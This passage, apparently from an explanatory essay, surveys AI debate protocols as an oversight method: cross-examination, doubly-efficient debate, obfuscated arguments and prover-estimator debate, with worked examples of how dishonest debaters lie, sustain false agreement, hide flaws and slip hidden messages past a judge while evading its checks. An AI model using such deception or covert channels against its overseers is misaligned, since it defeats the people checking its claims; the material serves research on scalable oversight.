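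The shared causal graph has problems in the same cases. The Alignment Research Center considers the problem especially hard when the predictor's concepts differ greatly from people's. Kori and Martin assume that the developer knows the process that generated the data and can draw its graph. If the graph uses human concepts such as "robber", "camera" and "diamond", filling it in from the predictor's state requires solving the same translation problem, and a simulator can fill it in from the footage instead. The graph also gives the simulator part of the human theory that it would otherwise have to learn.

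The graph may also omit important causes. If nobody knows that repeated reading can corrupt nearby memory, the graph will have no path from the reading to the camera. An honest reporter would then have to treat the hack as noise or attribute it to another cause, and either could look like an inconsistency. In a simulated world with known rules, a developer could draw the graph correctly, which would make the proposal testable. But the Alignment Research Center doubts that reporters that translate honestly in simulations would necessarily do so in the real world.

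Zero-sum rewards are also in tension with the agreement that the reporters are supposed to reach. But they don't strictly force the reporters to take opposing positions, although Kori and Martin write that they do. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a simplified debate in which each debater loses points for the distance between its answer and the judge's final belief, and gains points for the opponent's distance. The scores always add to zero, but both debaters can give the same answer and score zero each.

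The debaters can also agree on a falsehood. Suppose both say there is a 90% chance that the diamond is safe, and the judge believes them. One of them could switch to 10%. If it persuades the judge that the chance is only 20%, it is off by 10 points and its opponent by 70, so it gains the difference, 60. If the judge still believes 90%, it loses 80. The false agreement lasts if nobody can expose it, or if the penalty for the computation needed to expose it is larger than the debater's gain.

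But these scores don't reward agreement for its own sake. A simulator that can win without agreeing with the others gains nothing by spending computation on a shared story, so Kori and Martin's third factor of 10 disappears. A bonus for agreement would restore that factor, but the rewards would no longer be zero-sum, and reporters that settled on the same falsehood would also receive the bonus. Without the bonus, the simulator's overhead in their example is a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and it uses 10<sup>18</sup> times less computation than the direct translator.

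## Cross-examination and protocols with a cheap honest strategy

The reporters in Kori and Martin's design can adjust their stories as the debate goes on. Cross-examination prevents this by questioning a copy of a debater that has not seen the later part of the debate. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues arrived at the method at OpenAI after dishonest human debaters repeatedly evaded their opponents in test debates, as they describe in *Writeup* (2020).

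### Shifting definitions

Barnes and colleagues used people as stand-ins for capable models. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued about it before a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

In the early free-form debates, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with another question. The team then tried stricter formats, in which each round focused on one disputed claim. These formats revealed that a debater could also change what its words meant.

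One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. This argument depends on an ambiguity in "the iceberg". The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the tub doesn't overflow, because the air no longer displaces any water. The tub would overflow if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, but it doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain the ambiguity to a judge who found displacement confusing, and this didn't work reliably.

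### A question to an earlier copy

The write-up also has a simpler example, about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that three are no bigger than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks a copy of its opponent, saved just after it wrote those words, what "between" means.

| The copy's answer | Primes in the upper range | What the honest debater attacks |
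|---|---|---|
| Above 5 and up to 10 | 7 | The count of two |
| From 5 up to 10 | 5 and 7 | The total, which counts 5 twice |

In the example, the copy gives the first answer. The honest debater then attacks the count of two and quotes the answer to the judge. The copy can't choose a meaning to fit the attack because it has no information about which step the honest debater will attack. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote two that conflict. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

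In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that saved copies were one thing that made the team's rules feel much more promising. People can only imitate the method, but a developer can use it with a language model by deleting the later messages from the model's context.

Copies of an honest debater can each work out the answer when a question arrives, and they will normally agree because they are working out the same fact. Copies of a dishonest debater can't rely on the facts to keep their answers consistent, so they need a story, or a rule for generating one, that was fixed before the questioning began.

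Keeping a lie consistent under cross-examination can take very little computation. The dishonest debater in the example could adopt the rule that "between" leaves out the lower number. All its copies have the same weights, so they would all follow the rule and give consistent answers. It would still lose because the honest debater would know which step to attack, so cross-examination defeats simple lies without making them take much computation. Finding a story whose flaw no question can locate, if such a story exists, does take a lot of computation.

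Cross-examination also gives the honest debater more to do, since it must choose a useful question and work out which step the answer makes false. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows, including how it will answer. A commenter on their post objected that a debater might sensibly use its computation on its own case and learn little about its opponent's. One reply was that the debaters could share their internal computation as well as their weights, like two outputs of one model. That might solve the problem, but it would then be hard to separate the honest debater's work from the dishonest one's when applying a compute penalty.

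### Vague answers and false accusations

A dishonest debater can also avoid committing itself by replying that a claim is badly framed and is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues answer that it then can't use the claim in its own argument, because the honest debater would quote the evasion. They still think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might beat the rules. Some questions really are badly framed, so the judge has to tell an evasive reply from a careful one. A compute penalty makes this problem slightly worse, because "it depends" is one of the answers that take a model the least compute to give.

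An honest debater may also look inconsistent by accident. The rules let a debater ask about ten copies of its opponent the same question and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest model gives a stray answer 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten copies will give one, which a dishonest opponent can then show. If the model were as inconsistent as Lewis-Lim and colleagues' diabetes model, ten copies would produce a stray answer in about five debates out of six. Showing the judge all ten answers would fix this, but the judge would have more to read.

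False accusations were a bigger problem in the version for human debaters, which the team had not tested. Each side has two people, one of whom leaves the room. A debater who suspects that an opponent has changed an answer can challenge it. The opponent's partner then comes in, reads the debate only up to the disputed words and answers the same question. The challenger's partner sees both answers, and the challenger's side wins the debate if that partner correctly guesses which answer came from the person who had read less.

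Commenters pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should challenge whether or not anyone has lied. A challenger could also ask something so obscure that two honest partners would probably answer differently. One commenter proposed yes-or-no questions that the partners must answer the same way, but another noted that a team could then agree to say "yes" to everything. The guessing game is unnecessary with language models, but any rule that punishes inconsistency still has to ensure that debaters gain almost nothing from unfounded challenges.

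Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium. A debater may benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent while giving the same answers as its own copies, but its opponent is also a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, where teammates have to make the same move but cannot agree on it in secret. Training might then cycle between strategies instead of settling on honesty.

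### Doubly-efficient debate

In theory, cross-examination greatly enlarges the class of problems that a debate can settle, but that result assumes unlimited computing power, an assumption Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to avoid. They call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs far less.

In their model, Alice claims that a computation outputs "yes", and Bob disputes it. The computation can include questions of human judgement, such as whether a passage in a contract is clear. The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers each question without showing how it reached the answer. In training, the debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge asks an actual person. A debate therefore uses only as many human judgements as the judge requests, however many the debaters predict.

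A protocol has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest Alice with limited time wins with high probability, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, an honest Bob with limited time wins with high probability, whatever Alice does.

In both cases, the dishonest debater may use unlimited computation. If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debater wins every time.

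For a computation of *T* steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps and that the judge needs only a constant number of human judgements. In their protocol, Alice states what the memory contains halfway through the computation, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this until a single step is left, and the judge checks it. An honest Alice runs the computation once and looks up each halfway point. Bob reruns shorter and shorter pieces, which add up to a small multiple of *T*. The factor log *T* comes from keeping track of the current position in memory.

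A debate about a million-step computation takes about 20 rounds, and each round produces a full description of the computation's memory. If the memory is 10,000 bits, a judge without cross-examination must read roughly 200,000 bits. With cross-examination, the judge's work depends on the length of a single human question instead of the size of the memory. If questions are 1,000 bits long, the judge reads roughly 20,000 bits, ignoring constant factors.

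### A computation of eight steps

The protocol with cross-examination is simpler. Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step without reading the rest.

Suppose the question is whether at least three of four studies are sound. People would judge studies 1 and 2 sound and studies 3 and 4 flawed, so the answer is no. Alice claims it is yes.

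| Step | Instruction | Correct entry | Alice's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is study 1 sound? | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Is study 2 sound? | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Is study 3 sound? | No | Yes |
| 4 | Is study 4 sound? | No | No |
| 5 | Count the sound studies in steps 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Add 1 if step 3 is "yes" | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Add 1 if step 4 is "yes" | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | Is the count at least 3? | No | Yes |

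Four of Alice's entries differ from the correct ones, but only step 3 introduces an error. Steps 6, 7 and 8 follow correctly from what she wrote earlier. If Bob names step 6, the judge sees that 2 plus 1 is 3, and Alice wins. If he names step 3, the judge asks a person whether study 3 is sound, which is the only human judgement in the debate, and Bob wins.

Alice could instead admit that study 3 is flawed and write 3 at step 6 anyway. Bob would then name step 6, and the judge could check the addition without asking anyone. Alice can choose where to put the mistake, but she has to make one, because if every step followed from the earlier ones, the last entry would be correct too. Her entries are fixed before Bob chooses a step, so she can't move the mistake afterwards.

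### Cheap honesty and expensive lying

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their definition captures the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. It does so in the sense that the honest debater can win with a limited amount of work, while a liar can't win with any amount. The definition sets no minimum on the work a liar does before losing.

Suppose there are 1,000 studies and a model needs 500 tokens of reasoning to predict how people would judge each one. Writing down each of the roughly 2,000 entries takes one token.

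| The claim is | Honest debater's work | A dishonest debater's cheapest work |
|---|---|---|
| True | Alice judges every study: about 500,000 tokens | Bob names a step at random: about 10 tokens |
| False | Bob judges the studies until he finds a mistake: up to 500,000 tokens | Alice makes up all her entries: about 2,000 tokens |

When the claim is true, the honest side can use 50,000 times as many tokens as the dishonest side, but it still wins every debate, so training on wins and losses alone would favour it. Adding a compute penalty to the objective gives the dishonest debater a reason to lose with as little compute as possible. The honest debater will keep arguing as long as the penalty weight is too low for silence to score better.

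Even below that limit, the penalty can weaken the guarantee. If Alice makes up all her entries, Bob will find a mistake after testing a few steps, so he has little reason to test more. But Alice can also do the whole computation, change one judgement that decides the result and carry the change through the later steps. This lie takes as much compute as an honest run, and Bob may have to go through most of the studies to find it.

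Suppose that half of all claims are false and that the penalty for a full run is worth 0.2 of a win. Without the penalty, Bob would test everything, and no lie would succeed. With it, he has to weigh the penalty for a full check against the chance of catching a lie. In equilibrium, when the claim is false, Alice tells the careful lie about 22% of the time and makes everything up the rest of the time. If the first few steps look right, Bob carries out the full check only 80% of the time. About 4% of false claims therefore succeed, because the penalty, which was intended to discourage lying, also discourages checking.

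A penalty might help where the proof's assumptions fail. Human judgement is correct by definition in the theorem, but people make mistakes, and a liar with plenty of compute could search for questions that they get wrong. If people are wrong about one suitable question in 10,000, and examining each takes 500 tokens, the search takes 5 million tokens on average. That is ten times as many as the honest run in the example, and an honest debater doesn't need to search, so lying takes more compute here. The honest debater's advantage would disappear if training had already taught the model which mistakes people tend to make.

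The compute needed for an honest run is also small only relative to the computation in dispute. Testing every number below 2<sup>100</sup> to count the primes takes at least 2<sup>100</sup> steps, so a debate about that computation is no more feasible than the computation itself. Another theorem covers tasks where Alice has to propose a solution and defend it, but its count of the honest debater's work excludes finding the solution. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their approach by observing that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. A compute penalty would probably apply to the honest debater's search as well, while a liar can skip the search by making up a solution.

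The guarantee also covers only conclusions that people could have confirmed by reading the whole argument. One example of knowledge it leaves out, Barnes told Filan, is a rule of thumb that has worked on all of a model's training data. The model may be right to rely on the rule, but a judge couldn't confirm that without going through the data. The knowledge a direct translator is supposed to report may well be of this kind.

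### When people do not agree

People often disagree about whether a study is sound, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgement as random. Alice has to state a probability, such as a 75% chance that a person would call a study flawed, instead of writing "yes". A random draw with that probability then decides the entry. If Alice controlled the draw, she could always pick the result that helps her, so each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result is random as long as one of them is honest. If Bob thinks that 75% is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks many people the question and compares their answers with Alice's figure.

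Small errors in the judgements could add up over a long computation, so the theorem depends on a number *K*, which measures how sensitive the result is to them. If no judgement's probability is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer is off by at most *K* points. The honest debater does on the order of *K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T* work, and the protocol needs on the order of *K*<sup>2</sup> human judgements. For a computation of a million steps, the judge saves effort only if *K* is well below 1,000.

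The constants in the proof are very large. Even with *K* = 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. In a computation of 1,000 steps, each honest debater draws about 50 million samples per step. The proof was meant to show how the work grows, and much smaller numbers might be enough in practice.

The honest debater's advantage is also smaller than before, since the theorem guarantees that it wins only 60% of the time. With a penalty weight of λ, the honest side's guaranteed lead is

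0.2 − λ(*C*<sub>H</sub> − *C*<sub>L</sub>),

where *C*<sub>H</sub> is the honest debater's computation and *C*<sub>L</sub> is the liar's. If the liar's work is negligible, the lead disappears once the penalty for an honest run reaches a fifth of the value of a win. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable, but it takes about 130 repetitions to raise 60% to 99%. The honest debater has to do its work again each time.

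### One prover instead of two

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, proper incentives to debate, and at least one model that tells the truth. The equal-ability objection is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, where an honest debater with limited time beats a liar with unlimited time. But the honest debater must still be able to carry out the computation, and training must make it honest.

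Their alternative is an interactive proof, in which a single untrusted prover answers a judge's questions. An honest prover can convince the judge of a true claim, and the judge rejects a false claim with high probability. The classic results on interactive proofs require an explicit description of the whole computation, so they don't apply when the computation consults human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can work for every computation of this kind. For example, if the question is whether the number of "yes" answers among a million judgements is even, one false answer reverses the result, so the judge would have to check every judgement.

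Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, which means that the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong. One of their protocols works roughly as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and records each question with its answer. It sends the judge a short code calculated from the whole record, which makes it infeasible to change an entry later.
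2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The judge picks some entries at random, puts those questions to people and compares the answers.

If ε is 1%, a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong. Checking 300 random answers would find a wrong one about 95% of the time.

They also give a protocol for an oracle that can be written as a low-degree polynomial, a formula so structured that one random check reveals almost any false record. A database can be converted into this form, but it is hard to see how human judgement could be.

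| Assumption | Secure against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation | A prover with unlimited computation | On the order of *d*/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors |
| Robust computation | A prover limited to polynomial time | On the order of 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | A prover limited to polynomial time | 1 |

Here *d* is the number of layers of questions, where the questions in each layer may depend on answers from earlier layers. Polynomial time means the prover's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

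With a single prover, nobody has to spend compute finding an opponent's mistake. The honest prover still has to carry out the computation and construct the proof in polynomial time, which may be much more than *T* log *T*. A dishonest prover can make something up and fail using almost no compute, so the theorem again ensures that lies fail, but not that they take much compute. Every real model has limited computation even without a compute cap, so the protocols that assume a limited prover depend on whether the model can break the cryptography within its limit.

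The robustness assumption seems reasonable for many tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question, or rephrasing it, and taking the majority answer. This helps if people's mistakes are mostly independent, but not if a camera has been hacked, because everyone who watches the footage makes the same mistake. A correct proof built on their answers then leads to a false conclusion.

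### What a winning debater can still convey

In the version of doubly-efficient debate with random judgements, the judge has to tolerate small errors, so a debater can still pursue the kind of hidden aim that Holland and colleagues study. In their example, Alice is debating whether a bridge is unsafe and wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody has asked her to show. She can establish that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also points towards poor maintenance.

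In the formal model, the hidden message is a single yes or no. Alice adds a small amount Δ to every probability she reports if the message is yes, and subtracts it if the message is no. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is about 150*K*, her chance of winning hardly changes. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ<sup>2</sup>*T*, until she has conveyed the whole message. This result assumes that each step's probability lies between 1% and 99%, since a nearly certain step leaves little room for a shift. It also assumes that the judge doesn't already know the answer to the hidden question.

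With *K* = 1, the largest shift that is safe for Alice is about 0.04 percentage points. Δ<sup>2</sup>*T* then reaches 1 only after nearly 6 million steps, so this channel is very slow with the constants in the proof. It would be faster if the judge tolerated larger errors. A debater also has far more choices in ordinary language than in a list of probabilities, although the theorems don't measure how much a debater could convey with them.

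The check for persistent discrepancies lets Bob object to the average error over the last *W* steps as well as to the error in a single step. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant shift, and a window of 256 steps is long enough to detect the 0.04-point shift. Holland and colleagues prove that with this check, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who uses a detectable shift wins less than 1% of the time.

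This defence works against a shift that is always in the same direction. Alice could instead raise the odd-numbered probabilities and lower the even-numbered ones to signal yes, and do the reverse to signal no. The average error would be close to zero, but anyone who knew the code could still read the message. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied.

A compute penalty would do almost nothing to prevent such messages. Once Alice has decided what to convey, she needs only one extra addition or subtraction per step, while the honest estimate takes millions of samples. The penalty might lead her to draw fewer samples, which would make her reports noisier and leave less room for a safe shift. But an honest Alice would also draw fewer samples and lose more debates because of inaccurate estimates.

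## Who pays for an objection

In doubly-efficient debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. Recursive debate needs much less writing, but it requires Bob to know which of Alice's subclaims to dispute. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob disputes one, Alice splits that one, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

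### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Bob may know that an argument is false without knowing where it goes wrong. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 write-up of further experiments with human debaters, calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Identifying the false claim is much harder than picking X, because a debater who could always do it could keep halving the range until it reached a factor, and much of modern cryptography relies on nobody being able to factor numbers like this.

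Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. She then supports each in the same way, using further uncertain statements B and C, which gives four claims.

| Claim | False only when |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
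| If "if B, then A", then A | A and B are both false |
| If C, then "if A, then F" | A and C are both true |
| If "if C, then 'if A, then F'", then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice can keep splitting the claims until the chance that any particular one is false is as small as she likes.

Barnes and Christiano constructed obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and could not tell them apart from honest ones by their form. A judge who learned to distrust artificial-looking arguments might therefore still miss them. There seemed to be no easy way to find the mistake without checking every step.

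Suppose Alice splits a claim in two in each of ten rounds. The full argument has 1,024 smallest claims, one of them false, but she writes only the 20 claims she needs along the disputed path, which takes 1,000 tokens at 50 tokens each. If Bob needs 500 tokens to check each smallest claim, he needs about 256,000 on average to find the false one. Suppose also that, before the debate, the honest debater's case needed less compute than the other debater's.

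| Tokens | Honest debater | Dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Added by the obfuscated argument | 256,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 261,000 | 11,000 |

Without a debate, a compute penalty would have favoured the honest side. By the additive break-even condition, it still does if the debate adds less than 5,000 tokens more to the honest side's work than to the dishonest side's. Here the difference is 255,000 tokens, so the penalty favours the dishonest side. Each further round of splitting adds 100 tokens to Alice's work and doubles Bob's search.

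Bob will therefore give up if the penalty weight λ is above about 1/256,000 of a win per token. Under a compute cap, he still has a reason to search, but he may run out of tokens before he finds the flaw. If the cap leaves him 100,000 tokens for the search, he can check 200 of the 1,024 claims and will find the flaw about 20% of the time.

The team's debate rules already included a small score penalty for objections, which they called a recursion payment. A debater who wanted to choose the next subclaim had to give up a little of its score, and the debate ended if neither debater would do so. This stopped dishonest debaters from returning to the same question forever. In an obfuscated argument, though, the honest debater would be giving up score for a choice that is hardly better than a guess.

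### Why suspicion is not enough

If Bob could win by saying that an argument contains a flaw he can't locate, a dishonest Bob could use the same claim to defeat a long honest argument. The judge can't reliably tell these cases apart by checking a few steps, because every step of an honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of an obfuscated one. In the example with 1,024 claims, 100 random checks would miss the flaw about 90% of the time.

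Requiring debaters to give the real reasons for their beliefs doesn't help much either. An expert's actual reasoning often depends on concepts and shortcuts that a layperson can't check, so an honest debater also has to construct a different, longer argument for the judge. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend step by step to a layperson.

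The debaters could instead argue about whether the argument is suspicious. This might work for the RSA example, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. In physics, the expert may find an argument suspicious only because the approach feels messy, and a judge can't confirm that kind of rule of thumb in a debate.

Another suggestion is for both debaters to write out their full arguments in advance, so that each can quote unsupported passages from the other's. As with doubly-efficient debate, the limit is that many arguments are too long to write out.

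Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if an opponent could find its flaws by picking steps at random. Such an argument has to be small, or robust enough that it can't be wrong without containing many flaws. They doubt that such arguments could justify many important decisions. Later protocols are designed to do as much as possible within this restriction.

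### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that lets Bob, the estimator, doubt a claim without locating the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then has to choose a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and say whether his probability is too high or too low, so finding a mistake becomes her job instead of his.

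For example, suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so the obfuscation has not helped her.

The debate goes on for several rounds, and only the last compares Bob's probability with a human judgement. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% chance in an earlier round. Alice says this is too high and splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them. A random draw from those probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and they determine whether the original claim does. If Bob's new probabilities imply the claim is only 60% likely, Alice gains 0.3 on average, before weighting. Rewards grow each round, so that an honest Alice who finally catches Bob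 in a contradiction gains more than she lost earlier.

This scoring creates a new problem for honest provers. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on all ten of its subclaims being true. A dishonest Bob can give a distribution in which exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the one. His probability for each subclaim is only ten percentage points too low, but his distribution implies that the claim is certainly false.

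The protocol therefore needs *stable* arguments. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If the conclusion requires all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If it is a majority vote with two thirds of the votes in favour, ρ is about 4. A true claim loses if Alice can support it only with arguments that are too unstable, but instability does not help a false claim. The original version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's probability on its own.

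Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an honest Bob needs computation comparable to his opponent's. What they prove is that, for any Alice, there is a suitable Bob of size on the order of

*q* 2<sup>3*q*</sup> *n* *d*<sup>2</sup> / η<sup>2</sup>,

where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round, *n* is the length of a claim in bits, *d* is the number of rounds, and η is how much undeserved reward Bob can allow Alice. The size counts elementary operations, and each of them may be a call to Alice's own model.

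This grows only moderately if *q*, *d* and η stay fixed, but it can still be enormous. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 3.5 trillion operations for three subclaims per round, three rounds, claims of 1,000 bits, ρ = 1.5 and a target of at least 95% correct answers. With ten subclaims per round instead of three, it gives 7 million times as many. These are upper limits from a proof, and a real estimator might need far fewer operations. But they don't show that an honest estimator would use little enough compute to remain viable under a compute penalty.

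The proof also doesn't provide a feasible way to find this Bob, though it shows that a small enough one exists. It starts with equal probabilities for all outcomes and repeatedly corrects them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to get, so training would have to find Bob another way.

The honest prover's margin is also small. If the largest reward in the last round is 1, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, which is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three rounds. A penalty of 0.4% of the largest reward would cancel that amount.

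### One random check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for the same stable arguments, but Bob doesn't have to estimate how likely any claim is to be true. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A person judges the last subclaim.

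Their example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, and the claim is false, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she says support the claim, so if Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single lie is enough to reverse the result, and Bob has to check all 50 to be certain.

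| Papers out of 99 that Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

With 66 papers, ten random checks find a lie about 95% of the time, although Bob has no idea where the lies are.

The number ρ is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them were wrong. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible total weight. Bob picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, so they carry at least 1 of the total weight ρ, and Bob picks one of them with probability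 at least 1/ρ. This ρ equals the one in the corrected definition of stability.

Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose the conclusion also requires one particular dataset to be genuine. The dataset gets a weight of 1, the total rises to 4.9, and Bob checks the dataset about 20% of the time. If he picked evenly among the 67 answers, he would check it only 1.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues assume that a computation is robust, which lets a judge check a single prover's answers evenly at random. This is a special case in which equal weights are good enough.

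Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4, *q* = 99 and *d* = 3, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions catch a lie 95% of the time. Each repetition requires one human judgement, while the full argument has 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, smallest claims.

### What the honest side has to be able to afford

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only way to learn what people would judge is to ask. Suppose every split in an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the smallest claims are all different questions. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε whether the claim is true or false, an honest Bob and the judge together need at least

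(1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup>

answers, even if they can see the entire argument. Bob's own predictions of human judgements count towards this number if he has to work them out by asking.

The theorem is stated in terms of questions, but if Bob spends 500 tokens on each answer, it also gives the minimum computation that a penalty or cap must allow him. The figures below are for three rounds and 95% reliability.

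| ρ in each round | Answers needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58 | 29,000 |
| 10 | 900 | 450,000 |
| 50 | 112,500 | 56 million |
| 99 (every subclaim has to be true) | about 873,000 | 437 million |

Below these limits, no change to the rules can make the verdict reliable for arguments of this kind. The limits assume that Bob knows nothing about an answer until he asks. A model that has learned to recognise certain mistakes could manage with less, and Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. For very sensitive arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and debate only the less precise subclaims.

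In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Alice needs more compute than Bob. She has to answer every subclaim correctly in every round. With 99 subclaims and three rounds, that is 297 answers, or about 150,000 tokens at 500 tokens each. Bob only has to understand the structure of her argument well enough to find the weights. This is easy for a majority vote, but in general the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with *q*.

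A lying Alice could make up all 297 in a few hundred tokens. If 40 of the 99 papers support her claim and she picks 66 at random to call supportive, about 60% of those 66 labels will be false. If the later rounds are similar, she will be caught in about 21% of debates. To reduce that risk to 1 in 64, she has to know which papers actually support the claim, which takes as much work as being honest.

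So if a win is worth 1, a penalty weight above about 1.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> per token makes careless lying better than honesty in this example. Honesty is better than any lie if the weight is below 1/(ρ<sup>*d*</sup>*C*<sub>H</sub>), which is about 10<sup>−7</sup> here, where *C*<sub>H</sub> is the honest Alice's computation. A compute cap would have to allow the honest Alice the full 150,000 tokens in each debate.

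### Whether training finds the honest strategy

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob checks the sensitivity and picks subclaims with the calculated probabilities, whatever Alice does. The honest strategy is dominant for both players, so neither can do better by adapting to the other. The guarantee also holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

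In prover-estimator debate, Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough against the particular Alice he faces. The theorem is about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply to it. When training changes Alice, she may notice errors in Bob's probabilities that she used to miss, and Bob has to adjust again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. With a dominant strategy, what Bob learns against one version of Alice remains useful against the next. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, though they have not trained any models this way.

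A compute penalty can remove this advantage, because the strategy is dominant only when scores depend solely on winning. As in doubly-efficient debate, a penalty gives Bob a reason to check less if Alice is usually honest, so his best strategy again depends on hers.

Even without a penalty, debaters may have trouble learning what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to infer the judge's rule from a series of verdicts and are never told the true answers. Its theorems cover the best possible learners in small formal models, so gradient descent could do worse.

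In one of the paper's examples, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round, and there are two possible arguments, one good and one bad. If Alice uses the good argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob replies, but if she uses the bad one, the judge adopts Bob's answer. Alice starts with a random answer and a random argument and changes them only when she loses. In a quarter of cases, she starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If Bob agrees with her, she wins and repeats the mistake in every later round.

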